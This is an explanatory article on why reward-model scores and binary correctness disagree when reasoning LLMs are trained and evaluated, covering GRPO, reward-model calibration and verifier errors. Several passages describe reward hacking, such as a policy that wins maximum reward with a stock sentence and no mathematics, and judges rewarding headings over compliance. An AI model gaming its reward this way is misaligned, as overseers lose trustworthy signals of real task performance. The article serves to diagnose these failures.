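# Reward-model scores and binary correctness as measures of reasoning models, and why they disagree

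## Two ways to score a reasoning model

A reasoning model is a large language model that works through a problem in writing before it gives an answer. One common way to grade its output is binary correctness, which compares the final answer with a known correct answer and records a 1 or a 0. Another is to score the text with a reward model, a second model trained to give answers a numerical score that stands in for their quality. Both measures should rise as a reasoning model improves, but during training the reward model's score sometimes climbs while the number of correct answers stays at or near zero.

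A reasoning model can earn high scores from a reward model while getting almost every problem wrong. In *Reward Under Attack*, Tiwari, Tomar and colleagues (2026) trained a small model on problems from the 2024 AIME, an American mathematics competition for high-school students, using only a reward model's scores as feedback. With one reward model, the average score rose from about 0.1 to above 0.8, while accuracy peaked at 3 to 4%. With another, the score reached 1.0 within the first 100 training steps and accuracy dropped to 0%.

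### Sampling and reinforcement learning

*A Survey of Frontiers in LLM Reasoning* (Ke, Jiao and colleagues, 2025) describes the output of a reasoning model as a sequence of question, reasoning steps and answer. The model writes this sequence one token (a word or piece of a word) at a time. At each point it computes a probability for every token in its vocabulary, and the software draws one. In reinforcement learning terms, a model that produces answers with probabilities in this way is a policy. *Reward Modeling for Reinforcement Learning-Based LLM Reasoning* (Pan, Liang and Lin, 2026) defines the state as the question plus the text so far, the action as the next token, and the aim of training as maximizing the expected total reward.

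A policy samples its answers at random, so if it receives the same question eight times, it will usually write eight different answers, some perhaps right and others wrong. Its accuracy on a problem is therefore a probability, which researchers estimate by sampling. For example, in *Are Dense Rewards Worth Their Tokens in GRPO?*, Singh, Chen and colleagues (2026) draw eight answers to each of 200 problems that the model did not see in training and report the share that are correct.

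Reinforcement learning uses the same kind of sample to change the model. The trainer draws several answers to a question, scores each, and adjusts the model's parameters so that answers with above-average scores become more probable and the rest less so. In group relative policy optimization (GRPO), a widely used method, each answer in the group gets an "advantage":

advantage = (reward of this answer − mean reward of the group) ÷ standard deviation of the group's rewards

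In practice, a tiny constant in the denominator prevents division by zero. A positive advantage raises the probability of every token in the answer, and a negative one lowers it. In the basic version, all tokens in an answer share the same advantage. Singh and colleagues point out that this penalizes the good steps as well as the bad one when a solution goes wrong only in its last line.

This formula uses only the rewards the scorer supplies, and it favors the highest-scoring answers in the group whether or not they are true. If the rewards are ones and zeros and every answer in the group is wrong, all the advantages are zero and the model learns nothing from that question. This is an obstacle on hard problems. *What Broke & Why* (Verma, 2026), a practitioner's book on this kind of training, describes a model with 32 billion parameters for which the reward was exactly zero on roughly 70%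 of training steps. A graded score is an obvious alternative because it can differ between wrong answers.

### The scorers

A preference reward model is trained on pairs of answers to give the higher score to the one people preferred. An outcome reward model (ORM) scores a whole solution, usually as the chance that its final answer is correct, while a process reward model (PRM) scores each reasoning step. A rubric judge is a language model that scores an answer against a list of weighted criteria and adds up the results. All four produce learned estimates from the text. According to Liu, Xu and colleagues (2025) in *Enhancing Large Language Model Reasoning with Reward Models*, the main reasons to use such models are that they can score answers to questions that have no reference answer and can give feedback on the middle of a solution as well as the end.

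A verifier decides whether an answer counts as correct. In the rule-based form it is a short program that finds the final answer and compares it with the reference, or, for computer code, runs a set of tests. The strictest comparison is exact match, in which the extracted answer must equal the reference answer character for character. (The vocabulary is unsettled: Liu and colleagues note that reward models often go by the name "verifier models" too. Keeping the word for the right-or-wrong decision avoids a good deal of confusion.)

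Reinforcement learning can work with a rule-based check alone. According to *The Hitchhiker's Guide to Agentic AI* (2026), the developers of DeepSeek-R1, the reasoning model that popularized this kind of training, used no process reward model. Their reward was an accuracy score plus a weighted format score.

The number labelled "reward" on a training dashboard is often the sum of a format reward and a content reward. The format reward depends on whether the required sections are present and the result is in the required place. The content reward is a learned score for the substance of the answer or its reasoning. Li, Xue and colleagues (2025) define both in *From Perception to Punchline*, for a system that writes meme captions, a task with no answer key. They compute the format reward by plain string matching. For the content reward, a judge model grades the reasoning on four dimensions,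 such as how well it describes the image. It scores in bands of, for example, 1, 4 or 7 points, and the total is rescaled to between 0 and 1.

A score called a content reward may not track content. Li and colleagues checked this by prompting models to write captions at several intended levels of quality, then having candidate judges score them. In one set, one judge gave an average of 0.692 to the captions meant to be worst and 0.630 to those meant to be best. Another judge gave the same two groups 0.209 and 0.478. They used the second judge because its scores followed intended quality most clearly overall.

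A format reward can make average reward and accuracy diverge even when training is working correctly. *MMSearch-R1* (2025) trains a model to answer questions about images with the help of web search. Its reward is a weighted sum of an exact-match score and a format score, each 1 or 0, with a deduction from the exact-match part if the model searched. If the format weight were 0.1, a policy that got every question wrong could still raise its average reward from 0 to 0.1 by learning the required format. Verma says practitioners regularly report this pattern as a suspected bug, with the format reward at 1.0 and accuracy at exactly zero.

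The effect of a small format reward can be hard to spot. *Reinforcement Learning with Verifiable Rewards for Small Search Agents* (2026) compares three rewards for models that answer questions by querying a search engine: exact match only; F1, which gives partial credit for overlap with the reference answer; and F1 with a floor of 0.1 for well-formed wrong answers. In one set of runs, the version with the floor reached the highest training reward, 0.358, but the lowest peak rate of exact matches, 20.5%. Exact match alone peaked at a reward of 0.216 and a match rate of 21.6%. The rewards differ widely even though the match rates are too close to rank the methods, so raw reward totals are a poor guide to correctness here. A gap between reward and correctness is harder to explain when the reward for content rises, rather than the reward for format.

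### What people use the scores for

During training, the score is the feedback used to update the policy. In best-of-n selection, a developer uses the score without changing the policy, by sampling n answers to a question and keeping the one with the highest score. A researcher can also compare average scores before and after training, or between two models, and offer the difference as evidence that one is better.

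For best-of-n, the scorer only has to rank a good answer above the bad ones for the same question. Its scores can run high on easy problems or low on hard ones without affecting the choice, and selection can't help when all n answers are wrong. A scorer that selects well may still work poorly as a training signal. Liu and colleagues conclude from the comparisons they survey that PRMs often beat ORMs at selecting among multi-step solutions, but that their advantage is less clear in reinforcement learning. There, PRMs' noisier scores can lead to severe reward hacking, in which the model raises its score in ways that don't improve the intended quality.

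For a reward-model score to be evidence of improvement, an average of 0.8 must also represent the same quality after training as it did before. Training on the score puts this in doubt because it favors every feature of an answer that raises the score, whether or not that feature is related to correctness. It also moves the policy toward kinds of text that the reward model may never have seen.

Training on learned rewards can improve a reasoning model's accuracy. In *Calibrated Decision Rewards* (2026), a policy trained on scores from a judge that had no access to the reference answers improved from 72.2% to 76.8% accuracy, and a control run with random rewards did not show the same gain. *ScalePRM* (2025) reports 41.13% average accuracy on three mathematics benchmarks after training with a learned process reward, against 38% after training with correctness against the known answers. In both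 cases, the evidence for improvement is accuracy, which was measured separately from the learned reward. *Calibrated Decision Rewards* also logs correctness throughout training at zero weight, so researchers can monitor it without the policy learning from it.

Reward and accuracy can also rank models differently. *GRPO Training Dynamics for Small Language Models* (2026) trains several models on grade-school word problems. DeepSeek-7B has the highest reward, but the much smaller DeepSeek-R1-Qwen-1.5B has the highest accuracy. Anyone who wanted correct answers would have picked the wrong model by ranking on reward. Pan and colleagues caution that the algorithm, the data and the sampling procedure all affect results on either measure, so even a genuine gain is hard to attribute to the reward.

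### Four answers to one problem

The example below grades four answers to a word problem in both ways. The problem is "Pens come in packs of 12. Maria buys 5 packs and gives away 17 pens. How many pens does she have left?" The reference answer is 43. The model is told to write its result after the word "Answer", and the verifier compares that result with the string "43". The reward scores are invented for illustration. The advantages are calculated with the GRPO formula, treating the four answers as one group.

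| Answer | Exact match | Advantage from exact match | Reward score (invented) | Advantage from reward score |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| A. "Answer: 43" | 1 | +1.73 | 0.60 | −1.52 |
| B. "Five packs hold 60 pens, and 60 − 17 leaves 43. Answer: forty-three" | 0 | −0.58 | 0.80 | +1.18 |
| C. "Five packs of 12 make 60 pens. Maria gives away 17, so we subtract: 60 − 17 = 53. Answer: 53" | 0 | −0.58 | 0.75 | +0.51 |
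| D. "We identify the quantities, choose the operation that relates them, and check that the result is reasonable." | 0 | −0.58 | 0.70 | −0.17 |

Two of the four answers are right, exact match marks only one of them as correct, and the average reward is about 0.71. All three figures are calculated correctly, but they measure different things.

The two scorers would also train the policy differently. Training on exact match makes the bare "43" in A more probable and treats the other three responses as equally bad, although B is correct and D does not attempt the problem. Training on the reward score makes A less probable and favors B and, to a lesser degree, the faulty subtraction in C. Best-of-n selection by reward would choose B, but if the sample did not include B, it would choose C, a wrong answer, over A.

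Answers like C and D are realistic. *Process Rewards for Outcome-Guided Reasoning Steps in LLM Reinforcement Learning* (2026) treats high process scores for fluent but incorrect solutions as a central failure of training on PRMs. As for D, one of the policies that Tiwari and colleagues trained ended up producing a single stock opening sentence with no mathematics, and the reward model gave it the maximum score.

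Suppose that before training, the policy mostly wrote attempts that added 12 to 5 and stopped there, and the reward model scored these at 0.30. After training, nearly all its answers resemble just one of B, C or D. Whichever one it is, the average reward has more than doubled and exact match is still zero.

If the answers resemble C, the policy has made partial progress. It sets the problem up properly but gets the subtraction wrong, and the rising score reflects a real gain that a right-or-wrong grade cannot register. If they resemble D, the policy has exploited the reward model by writing text that scores higher but is no closer to 43. If they resemble B, the policy can solve the problem and the correctness check is faulty. Verma encountered a version of this when an evaluation cut a model's answers off at 512 tokens, before the final result, and took a number from the working instead,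 which made the model look broken. With longer outputs, its lengthy reasoning mode switched off and a stricter reading of the final answer, the model scored 90.5%.

The three cases look much the same on a chart, with a rising line above a flat one. Telling them apart requires information that isn't on the chart, and the easiest way to start is by reading the answers.

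## What a reward-model score measures

The invented scores for the four pen answers ranged from 0.60 to 0.80. For a real reward model, the meaning of a 0.20 gap or a 0.71 average would depend on how its developers trained it. Scores learned from preferences and scores learned as probabilities of correctness look alike on a chart but support different conclusions.

### Scores learned from preferences

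A preference reward model gives answer a to prompt x the score r(x, a). The usual training objective is the Bradley–Terry model, named after the two statisticians who published it in 1952. It treats the difference between two scores as a prediction about which answer people will prefer:

P(a preferred to b) = σ(r(x, a) − r(x, b)), where σ(z) = 1 ÷ (1 + e^(−z))

The function σ turns any number into a probability. Equal scores predict an even split, a gap of one point predicts that 73% of judgments will favor the higher-scoring answer, and two points predict 88%. Training minimizes the average of log(1 + e^(r(x, rejected) − r(x, chosen))) over pairs ranked by people or automated judges (Malik, Pyatkin and colleagues, 2025, *RewardBench 2*). The logarithm is close to zero when the chosen answer scores far above the rejected one, and large when it scores far below.

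Both formulas use only differences between answers to the same prompt. Adding a constant k(x) to every score for prompt x therefore has no effect:

[r(x, a) + k(x)] − [r(x, b) + k(x)] = r(x, a) − r(x, b)

If the pen answers had scored 5.60 to 5.80 instead of 0.60 to 0.80, every predicted preference would be the same, and so would the training loss. This added constant can also differ from prompt to prompt, and the preference data don't determine it. Some developers add a term that does, such as the regularization term based on the squared score in *Rethinking Reward Model Evaluation* (Wen, Lou and colleagues, 2024). This penalty pulls the average score for each prompt toward zero, but that is only a convention. A prompt with two excellent answers would then have the same average as a prompt with two poor ones.

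The size of a score gap also depends partly on the people who labeled the data. Wen and colleagues simulate annotators by dividing the true difference in quality by a noise parameter β before applying σ. A reward model that fits these labels perfectly learns the true differences divided by β, so the same difference in quality produces a bigger score gap when the annotators are more consistent (a smaller β).

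For these reasons, average scores from different prompt sets or different reward models are not comparable. Malik and colleagues make the point about reward models in a footnote, and they convert scores to ranks within each prompt before combining them across reward models. Similarly, Li and colleagues treat humor scores as comparable only among memes that share a template. In their small pilot on image captions, a judge that scored captions one at a time gave all 160 exactly 4.0 on every dimension. Three judges that instead compared pairs of captions for the same image reached a preference in 48 of 60 comparisons.

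However, the constants cancel when a researcher compares two checkpoints (saved versions of the policy from different points in training) on the same set of prompts. Suppose k(x) is 4 for an easy prompt and −1 for a hard one. The old checkpoint's answers score 0.5 and 0.2 above those constants, and the new checkpoint's score 0.9 and 0.4 above. The old average is 1.85 and the new one is 2.15. The difference of 0.30 is the mean of the two real gains, 0.4 and 0.2. If the researcher had tested the new checkpoint only on the easy prompt, its average would have been 4.9, and most of the apparent gain would have come from the constant.

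This problem doesn't affect training, because GRPO subtracts the group's mean reward, which removes the constant. It can affect the chart of average reward during training, because each point usually averages over a different batch of prompts. The constants add noise if the batches are random samples, and they can add a trend if the trainer moves from easy prompts to hard ones.

Even a clean comparison on fixed prompts has two limits. First, the remaining score difference predicts preference, and no value on the scale corresponds to "correct." A policy can gain a full point by replacing a bad wrong answer with a more presentable wrong one. Second, a reward model's biases do not cancel. Malik and colleagues scored eight models' answers to 977 prompts and found that reward models give slightly higher scores to text from the model family they were built on. This matters less when comparing two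 checkpoints of one policy than when comparing two different models, where the bias could be mistaken for a difference in quality.

### Scores learned as probabilities

An outcome reward model learns from solutions labeled right or wrong. The usual training loss is lowest when a solution's score equals the fraction of similar solutions that are right, so a score of 0.8 means that about four in five similar solutions are correct. Adding a constant, such as 0.2, to every score would increase the loss, so an individual score has meaning on its own.

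A scorer is calibrated if, for every value p, a fraction p of the answers it scores p are correct. The expected calibration error measures departures from calibration. To compute it, researchers sort answers into bands by score, find the gap between the average score and the accuracy in each band, and average the gaps, weighting each band by its number of answers. Suppose 100 answers score about 0.8 and 60 are correct, while another 100 score about 0.3 and 30 are correct. The gaps are about 0.2 and 0, so the expected calibration error is about 0.1.

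If an outcome reward model is calibrated on a set of answers, its average score on that set equals the policy's accuracy. So if the average score is 0.8 and the accuracy is near zero, the scores are miscalibrated on those answers.

A reward model's calibration depends on the set of answers it scores, and training the policy changes that set. Suppose the starting policy is right 80% of the time when it ends an answer with a line checking its result, and the reward model has learned to score such answers at 0.8. If training leads the policy to add a checking line to every answer, the scores will move toward 0.8 even if accuracy doesn't. The reward model would then be miscalibrated on the new answers, though its parameters haven't changed.

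Some process reward models estimate the probability that a step is valid, while others estimate the probability that a solution continued from that step will reach the right answer. A true but useless remark should score high with the first kind and may score low with the second, so a calibration test has to use labels that match what the model estimates.

### From step scores to a total

To get one number per solution from a process reward model, a developer has to combine the step scores. The table applies five rules for doing this to two invented solutions. Solution X has four steps, scored 0.95, 0.95, 0.40 and 0.95. Solution Y has eight steps, each scored 0.80.

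| Rule | X | Y | Higher | What the total reflects |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Last step | 0.95 | 0.80 | X | The state of the solution at its end |
| Minimum | 0.40 | 0.80 | Y | The weakest step |
| Product | 0.34 | 0.17 | X | The chance that every step is right, if the step scores are independent probabilities |
| Geometric mean | 0.77 | 0.80 | Y | The typical step, with the effect of length removed |
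| Sum | 3.25 | 6.40 | Y | Step quality and the number of steps together |

A rise in the overall score therefore means different things under different rules. The minimum rises only if the weakest step improves. The last-step score can rise even if an earlier error remains. If the step scores estimate the chance of a correct final answer, the last one is close to an outcome score. The product falls as a solution gets longer, even if every step is good. Five steps at 0.95 give 0.77, and twenty give 0.36. The sum grows with each step that has a positive score, so ten mediocre steps at 0.6 total 6.0 and beat five strong ones at 0.9, which total 4.5. Reinforcement learning maximizes total reward, so a trainer who rewards each step with its positive score is using the sum, and the policy can raise it by writing more steps.

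*StrictPRMBench* (Zheng, 2026) tests how much the rule for combining step scores matters by changing only that rule and using the same stored pools of 32 solutions per problem. With a process reward model from Alibaba's Qwen family, the product and the geometric mean selected different solutions on 121 of 500 grade-school problems and 216 of 500 harder ones. Accuracy hardly changed. Both rules selected correct solutions to 447 of the grade-school problems, and on the harder set the product did so for 372 and the geometric mean for 369. In most of the disagreements, both selected solutions were correct.

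Zheng also deleted one step from a solution, rescored it and added the edited copy to the pool. Deleting a step removes a factor below 1, which raises the product unless the remaining scores fall. In all 14 combinations of seven scorers and two problem sets, the deletion changed the selected solution more often with the product than with the geometric mean, by 9.6 percentage points on average. For the Qwen scorer, the difference was one or two points, too small to rule out chance. These results concern selection among finished solutions, whereas a policy in training has far more opportunity to adapt its answers to the scoring rule.

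### Wrong numbers and wrong rankings

A reward-model score can be numerically wrong and still rank answers correctly. Wahi (2026), in *Optimizing the Score, Losing Sight of the Task*, gives the simplest case, a proxy equal to the true reward plus a constant. Every score is miscalibrated, but the order of the answers is unchanged, so best-of-n selection with this proxy cannot systematically lower true quality as n grows. The table compares this case with two others, using two right answers and two wrong ones.

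| Scorer | Right | Right | Wrong | Wrong | Average | Best-of-4 picks |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| True reward | 1.0 | 1.0 | 0.0 | 0.0 | 0.5 | A right answer |
| True reward + 0.3 | 1.3 | 1.3 | 0.3 | 0.3 | 0.8 | A right answer |
| Same score for everything | 0.5 | 0.5 | 0.5 | 0.5 | 0.5 | One at random |
| Misranking scorer | 0.4 | 0.2 | 0.9 | 0.5 | 0.5 | A wrong answer |

The scorer that gives everything 0.5 is perfectly calibrated on these answers but useless for choosing between them. The misranking scorer's average matches the accuracy exactly, but optimizing for its score makes a wrong answer more probable. The offset scorer's average is the furthest of the three from the accuracy, but optimizing for its score does no harm.

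On a training chart, the size of the gap between reward and accuracy is therefore weak evidence. Wahi notes that the gap depends on the proxy's units and offset, and suggests also reporting how much it has changed from its value for the starting policy. A constant offset that produces a gap of 0.3 before training would also produce a gap of 0.3 afterward. If the gap widens during training, a constant offset can't be the reason, and the policy must be moving toward answers that the reward model overrates more. This calculation requires both measures to be on a common scale, so it works when the reward is a probability but not when it is a raw preference score.

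### Does a good reward model produce a good policy?

Researchers mostly evaluate reward models by pairwise accuracy, the share of ranked pairs in which the better answer gets the higher score. Pairwise accuracy depends only on the order of the scores, so added constants and differences in scale don't affect it. Several studies have examined whether it predicts the results of using the reward model.

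Wen and colleagues built a setting in which the true reward is known. They trained ten reward models on the same preference data after flipping a different share of the labels for each. They used each model in turn as the "golden" reward and the other nine as proxies, which gave 90 pairs. For each pair, they optimized a policy on the proxy by best-of-n selection or with proximal policy optimization (PPO), an earlier algorithm related to GRPO. They compared the resulting gain in golden reward with the gain from optimizing the golden model directly.

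The rank correlation between a proxy's accuracy and the resulting policy's performance was 0.75 for best-of-n and 0.61 for PPO, where 1 means the two rankings are identical. Wen and colleagues call the link weak, which understates correlations of this size, but proxies with similar accuracy did lead to policies of quite different quality. The link was weakest for mathematics, where accuracy had a correlation of 0.61 with best-of-n results but only 0.15 with PPO results. Calibration error predicted performance poorly, with correlations of 0.17 for best-of-n and 0.06 for PPO. So calibration helps a researcher interpret a score, but in this experiment it did little to predict whether the score was good to train on.

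Their analysis also shows why part of a reward gain may be illusory when nobody is exploiting anything. Assume that the proxy equals the true reward plus independent noise, both normally distributed. On average, the true gain is then the proxy gain multiplied by

variance of true reward ÷ (variance of true reward + variance of noise)

If the two variances are equal, half of the gain is real. Under the same assumptions, such a reward model ranks 75% of pairs correctly, which would be respectable on many benchmarks. In the experiments, some proxies followed this pattern. With others of similar accuracy, the golden reward fell as optimization continued, which independent noise cannot explain.

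These results all rely on synthetic standards, with flipped labels as the source of error and no penalty to keep the PPO policy near its starting point. A later paper, *What Makes a Reward Model a Good Teacher?* (Razin, Wang et al., 2025), points to another factor, reward variance, which is how widely the scores spread over the answers the policy actually produces. If a reward model gives all of those answers nearly the same score, the training signal almost vanishes, even if the scores rank them perfectly. The paper proves that the time needed to raise the expected reward by a set amount grows at least as fast as the variance to the power −1/3. With everything else fixed, cutting the variance by a factor of 1,000 makes this minimum time ten times longer.

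In their main experiment, Razin and colleagues trained a language model with 2.8 billion parameters and used a strong existing reward model as the ground truth. They trained five proxy reward models on different mixtures of on-policy pairs, sampled from the language model itself, and off-policy pairs, written by other models. A sixth proxy was the ground truth with smaller gaps between its scores but the same ranking, so it was 100% accurate but had a variance of 0.111. The other five had variances of 0.314 to 0.630 and on-policy accuracy of only 59% to 66%, yet they raised the true reward faster. After one pass through the data, the increase in true reward had a correlation of 0.83 with variance and −0.51 with off-policy accuracy. The sixth proxy contributes to that negative correlation, and Razin and colleagues say the sign can differ with other reward models. The average of variance and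 accuracy was the best predictor of the increase, with a correlation of 0.94.

Accuracy also depended on which model wrote the test answers. The proxy trained only on other models' answers had the highest off-policy accuracy of the five, 76%, and the lowest on-policy accuracy, 59%. A benchmark made of other models' answers would have ranked it first, even though reward models of that type worked poorly for training and tended to cause reward hacking.

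A fast-rising score shows that the reward model gives the policy's answers widely different scores, but it may not rank them correctly. In a further experiment with four public reward models, the one with the lowest benchmark score had the highest variance for every policy tested. It produced the largest increase in its own score, but the true reward did not rise correspondingly because the model was inaccurate. GRPO divides by the group's standard deviation, which magnifies small gaps and might be expected to soften the effect of low variance, but Razin and colleagues report that their conclusions also hold for GRPO.

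*RewardBench 2* tests prediction on a larger scale. The benchmark has 1,865 prompts in six areas, and in most of them the reward model must give its highest score to the one correct answer among four, so guessing earns 25%. Malik and colleagues used 113 reward models to choose among 16 sampled answers on seven standard tests. The benchmark score predicted the results well, with a correlation of 0.87. They then trained one starting policy with PPO against 17 reward models. Four of those are enough to show the pattern:

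| Reward model | Benchmark score | Best-of-16 result | Result after PPO |
|---|---|---|---|
| Same family as the policy, strong | 68.7 | 52.4 | 59.8 |
| Same family, middling | 49.8 | 48.0 | 60.2 |
| Same family, trained on reversed labels | 6.1 | 20.8 | 38.0 |
| Different family, strongest | 72.9 | 56.4 | 54.5 |

The two result columns average different sets of tests, so scores can be compared only within a column. The policy scored 54.1 before PPO. The benchmark can be used to identify a terrible reward model, but scores between 49.8 and 68.5 are almost useless for predicting the outcome of training. The reward model that was best at selecting answers added only 0.4 points when used for training, which Malik and colleagues attribute to its coming from a different model family than the policy. Two reward models from the policy's family that were trained on different prompts also did worse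 than their benchmark scores suggested. Malik and colleagues recommend using the recipe of a high-scoring reward model to train a new one from one's own base model, rather than downloading the highest-scoring model.

One part of the benchmark measures how much scores vary among equally good answers. The prompt "Name a color of the rainbow" has seven correct answers, and a reward model does well if it scores all seven above every wrong answer and the gap between right and wrong answers is larger than the spread among the right ones. When that spread is wide, training pushes the policy from one correct answer toward another, which raises the average reward without changing correctness.

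### Right verdicts for wrong reasons

Pairwise accuracy also doesn't show why one answer scored higher. That is hard to examine in a model that outputs only a score, but generative reward models write out their reasons before giving a verdict. In *Outcome Accuracy is Not Enough*, Wang, Liu and colleagues (2026) compared those reasons with the ones human experts gave for the same judgments. They split each expert's explanation into separate points and had another model match them, one to one, with the reward model's reasons. The reward model's "rationale consistency" is the average share of human points that were matched.

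The best of 19 models reached a rationale consistency of only about 0.4. OpenAI's o3 and o3-mini had similar accuracy, but o3-mini's rationale consistency was almost 50% lower. In one example, a user asked for advertisements of limited length for a product called Tips, and both models correctly chose response B. o3's reasons included that response A exceeded the limit and never named the product, and they matched three of the experts' four points. o3-mini's reasons matched none of the four, and included B's emoji and a heading with the words "Under 100 Characters".

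A judge with habits like these is accurate only while good answers also have the right headings. Once a policy trains on its verdicts, the policy can add the heading more easily than it can comply with the prompt. Training a judge only on whether its verdicts are right seems to encourage these habits. In experiments by Wang and colleagues, it lowered rationale consistency from 0.25 to 0.21 and raised the share of reasons that praised one response without comparing it to the other from 18% to 62%. Scaling the reward for correct verdicts by the quality of the reasons raised consistency to 0.37. A policy trained with the resulting judge scored 69% on a creative-writing benchmark, compared with 62% for one trained with the verdict-only judge. On a set of difficult general prompts, the advantage was about two points, and the confidence intervals overlapped.

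The measure gives no credit for a sound reason that the experts did not list, and the reasons a model writes down may not be the ones that produced its verdict. The study also covers only generative judges. Researchers have to infer from a scalar reward model's scores whether it relies on similar shortcuts.

One way to do that is to vary quality deliberately and check whether the score changes with it. The caption test that Li and colleagues used to choose their judge had five levels of intended quality. From the lowest level to the highest, the judge they adopted gave captions from one model average scores of 0.21, 0.23, 0.10, 0.40 and 0.48, and captions from another model 0.28, 0.65, 0.73, 0.77 and 0.69. The scores drop at the third level in the first series and at the highest level in the second, although Li and colleagues describe the growth as consistent. The content reward generally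 separates poor captions from good ones, but a small rise in it could still accompany a decline in quality.

The five levels describe what the prompts asked for, not necessarily what the models wrote, so some of the dips may come from the captions rather than the judge. In mathematics, a researcher can remove that doubt by inserting one known error into a correct solution, then a second, and checking that the score falls each time.

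## What binary correctness measures

Testing a reward model with planted errors requires knowing which answers are right. During training, that information comes from a verifier, which can mark a correct answer 0 (a false negative) or a wrong answer 1 (a false positive). Even a verifier that made neither mistake would grade only the final answer, and a policy can reach the right answer through faulty reasoning.

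### Extract, normalize, compare

A rule-based verifier extracts the final answer from the text, normalizes it (by removing spaces or formatting marks, for example) and compares it with the reference. An error at any of these steps can make the verifier reject a correct answer or accept a wrong one, as these invented responses to the pen problem show. The reference answer is still 43.

| Step | How a good response gets 0 | How a wrong response gets 1 |
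|---|---|---|
| Extract | The output limit cuts the text off after "5 × 12 = 60", and the extractor returns 60 | "60 − 17 = 43, and 43 + 12 = 55. Answer: 55", if the extractor accepts a 43 anywhere in the text |
| Normalize | "43.", if the normalizer keeps the period | "4.3", if the normalizer strips all punctuation |
| Compare | "86/2", if the comparison is character by character | "43.4", if the comparison rounds to whole numbers |

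A truncated response contains no final answer, so a 0 describes the text correctly but is weak evidence of whether the policy can solve the problem. Truncation was part of the reason Verma's model looked broken. Gupta and Joshi (2026), in *Checking the Checkers*, a survey of 58 studies of verifier errors, report that the choice of extraction method alone can change scores on a standard mathematics test by up to 10 points.

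*Where the Verifier Fails* (Xin, 2026) measures the other two steps by rewriting 4,990 reference answers in ways that cannot change their mathematical meaning, such as adding a period or leaving a fraction unreduced. Any rejection of a rewrite is therefore certain to be a false negative, and no human or second model has to check it. Across 307,420 verdicts, some of them on deliberately wrong answers, four common verifier setups accepted between 53.8% and 95.2% of the equivalent rewrites they were designed to handle. Two of the four were configurations of the same program, math-verify, and they disagreed on 49.9% of the pairs. In math-verify's default configuration, whitespace and punctuation caused 93.0% of the failures, and an expression that passed on its own could fail with a period after it. Real models do not produce these variants in equal proportions, so the rates do not show how many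 points a given model loses.

Xin also found false positives in a verifier that accepts any number within 0.01% of the reference. It rejected every off-by-one answer below 10,000 and accepted every one from 10,000 up, because 10,001 differs from 10,000 by exactly 0.01%. The same verifier returned no verdict on 12.7% of the equivalent rewrites and judged the rest correctly. Training code that records a missing verdict as 0 would mark those correct answers wrong.

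Gupta and Joshi describe a study of a model's answers that had been marked wrong, which found that 16.4% were correct but had been rejected because the reference was incomplete or the comparison had failed. For computer code, grading tends to make the opposite error and accept wrong programs, because they can pass a limited set of tests. When researchers expanded the tests for one standard set of programming problems 80-fold, pass rates fell by as much as 28.9%.

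### One set of answers, three accuracies

A small 2026 audit tested the extraction step separately. Qwen2.5-0.5B, a model with half a billion parameters, wrote 500 responses to grade-school word problems from the GSM8K dataset. The prompt told it to put its final answer inside answer tags. Another language model, Claude Haiku 4.5, identified the final answer in each response, and the auditor compared the output of three extractors with the answers Claude identified.

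In the table, precision is the share of accepted responses that were correct, and recall is the share of correct responses that the extractor accepted. F1 is their harmonic mean, 2 × precision × recall ÷ (precision + recall). The last column is calculated from the audit's counts.

| Extractor | Precision | Recall | F1 | Accuracy it would report |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Last number in the text | 0.962 | 0.914 | 0.938 | 26.6% |
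| Lenient (the right number anywhere) | 0.703 | 0.964 | 0.813 | 38.4% |
| Strict tag (only inside the tags) | 0.957 | 0.314 | 0.473 | 9.2% |

The judge marked 140 of the 500 responses (28%) as correct. The strict-tag extractor missed 96 of these, mostly because the model had left out the tags. The lenient extractor credited 57 wrong responses in which the right number appeared somewhere in the working. The same responses therefore give an accuracy of 9% with the strict extractor and 38% with the lenient one.

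The audit covers one small model and a single random seed, and it treats another language model's judgments as ground truth. The auditor labeled 50 responses by hand, agreed with the judge on 48, and attributed the two disagreements to errors in the hand labels. The ranking also depends on how this particular policy formats its answers. When the auditor trained the model with the strict-tag check as its reward, the share of responses in the required format rose from 41.7% to 89.0%, and a strict extractor misses far fewer correct answers when the policy usually follows the format.

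Strict-tag accuracy rose from 10.0% to 27.0% in the same run, which looks like a model learning arithmetic. But among the responses that used the tags, accuracy went from about 24% to only about 30%. If the policy had learned the tags and nothing else, its measured accuracy would still have reached about 21%, so roughly two-thirds of the gain was formatting. (A companion run that rewarded only the tags left the model with almost no correct answers.)

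### How often larger studies find errors

The strict-tag extractor is an extreme case, but rule-based verifiers typically have high precision and lower recall. *From Accuracy to Robustness* (Huang, Zeng et al., 2025) tested three widely used verifiers on responses to problems from four mathematics datasets. The standard was GPT-4o's labels, which agreed closely with human judgments in a check of 1,000. All three verifiers had a precision above 99%, but average recall was 86%, and it fell to 78% on the hardest dataset. A typical error is to reject "180 minutes" when the reference answer is "3 hours".

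Recall was also lower for stronger models, because they solve more of the complex problems whose answers come in forms the rules don't cover. Measured accuracy can therefore understate a strong model's accuracy more than a weak one's, and as a policy improves, its measured accuracy may rise less than its true accuracy. Rejecting correct answers affected training too. When Huang and colleagues had a small language model recheck the rejected answers, the best average accuracy after training rose from 55.0% to 57.3%.

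Rule-based verifiers do much worse on answers that aren't mathematical. *VerifyBench* (Yan, Jiang and colleagues, 2025) tested verifiers on 1,000 questions, each with one response that human annotators had marked correct and one they had marked incorrect. Math-verify judged 83.6% of the responses correctly when the answer was a number, 72.0% when it was an algebraic expression, 19.4% for multiple choice and 8.6% for free text. A program that rejected everything would have scored 50%, so the last two figures can't come from false negatives alone. Perhaps responses counted as errors when Math-verify returned no verdict. Either way, the two figures come from using Math-verify on answers it wasn't designed to check, and they are poor estimates of its false-negative rate.

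Language models that judge a response against the reference answer were much more flexible than rules, and GPT-4o scored 93.2% on the same questions. It scored 72.6% on a harder set, chosen because several language models disagreed about the answers, and math-verify beat every judge on the numerical items. Choosing questions this way puts language models at a disadvantage, so the comparison favors the rules. Removing the reference answer lowered the accuracy of one judge, Llama 4 Scout, from 90.0% to 74.0%.

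A judge trained for verification can still be too strict. *VerifyBench* (Li, Li and colleagues, 2026), a different benchmark with the same name, uses 3,989 advanced questions in mathematics and science. One specialized verifier, xVerify-8B-I, judged 81.6% of the mathematics responses accurately but accepted only 55.8% of the correct ones. The benchmark's annotators also had to decide what counts as correct, and they marked a response wrong if it derived the right result but then stated a different final answer.

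Gupta and Joshi give a formula that connects these error rates to the accuracy a researcher sees:

measured accuracy = FP + (1 − FP − FN) × true accuracy

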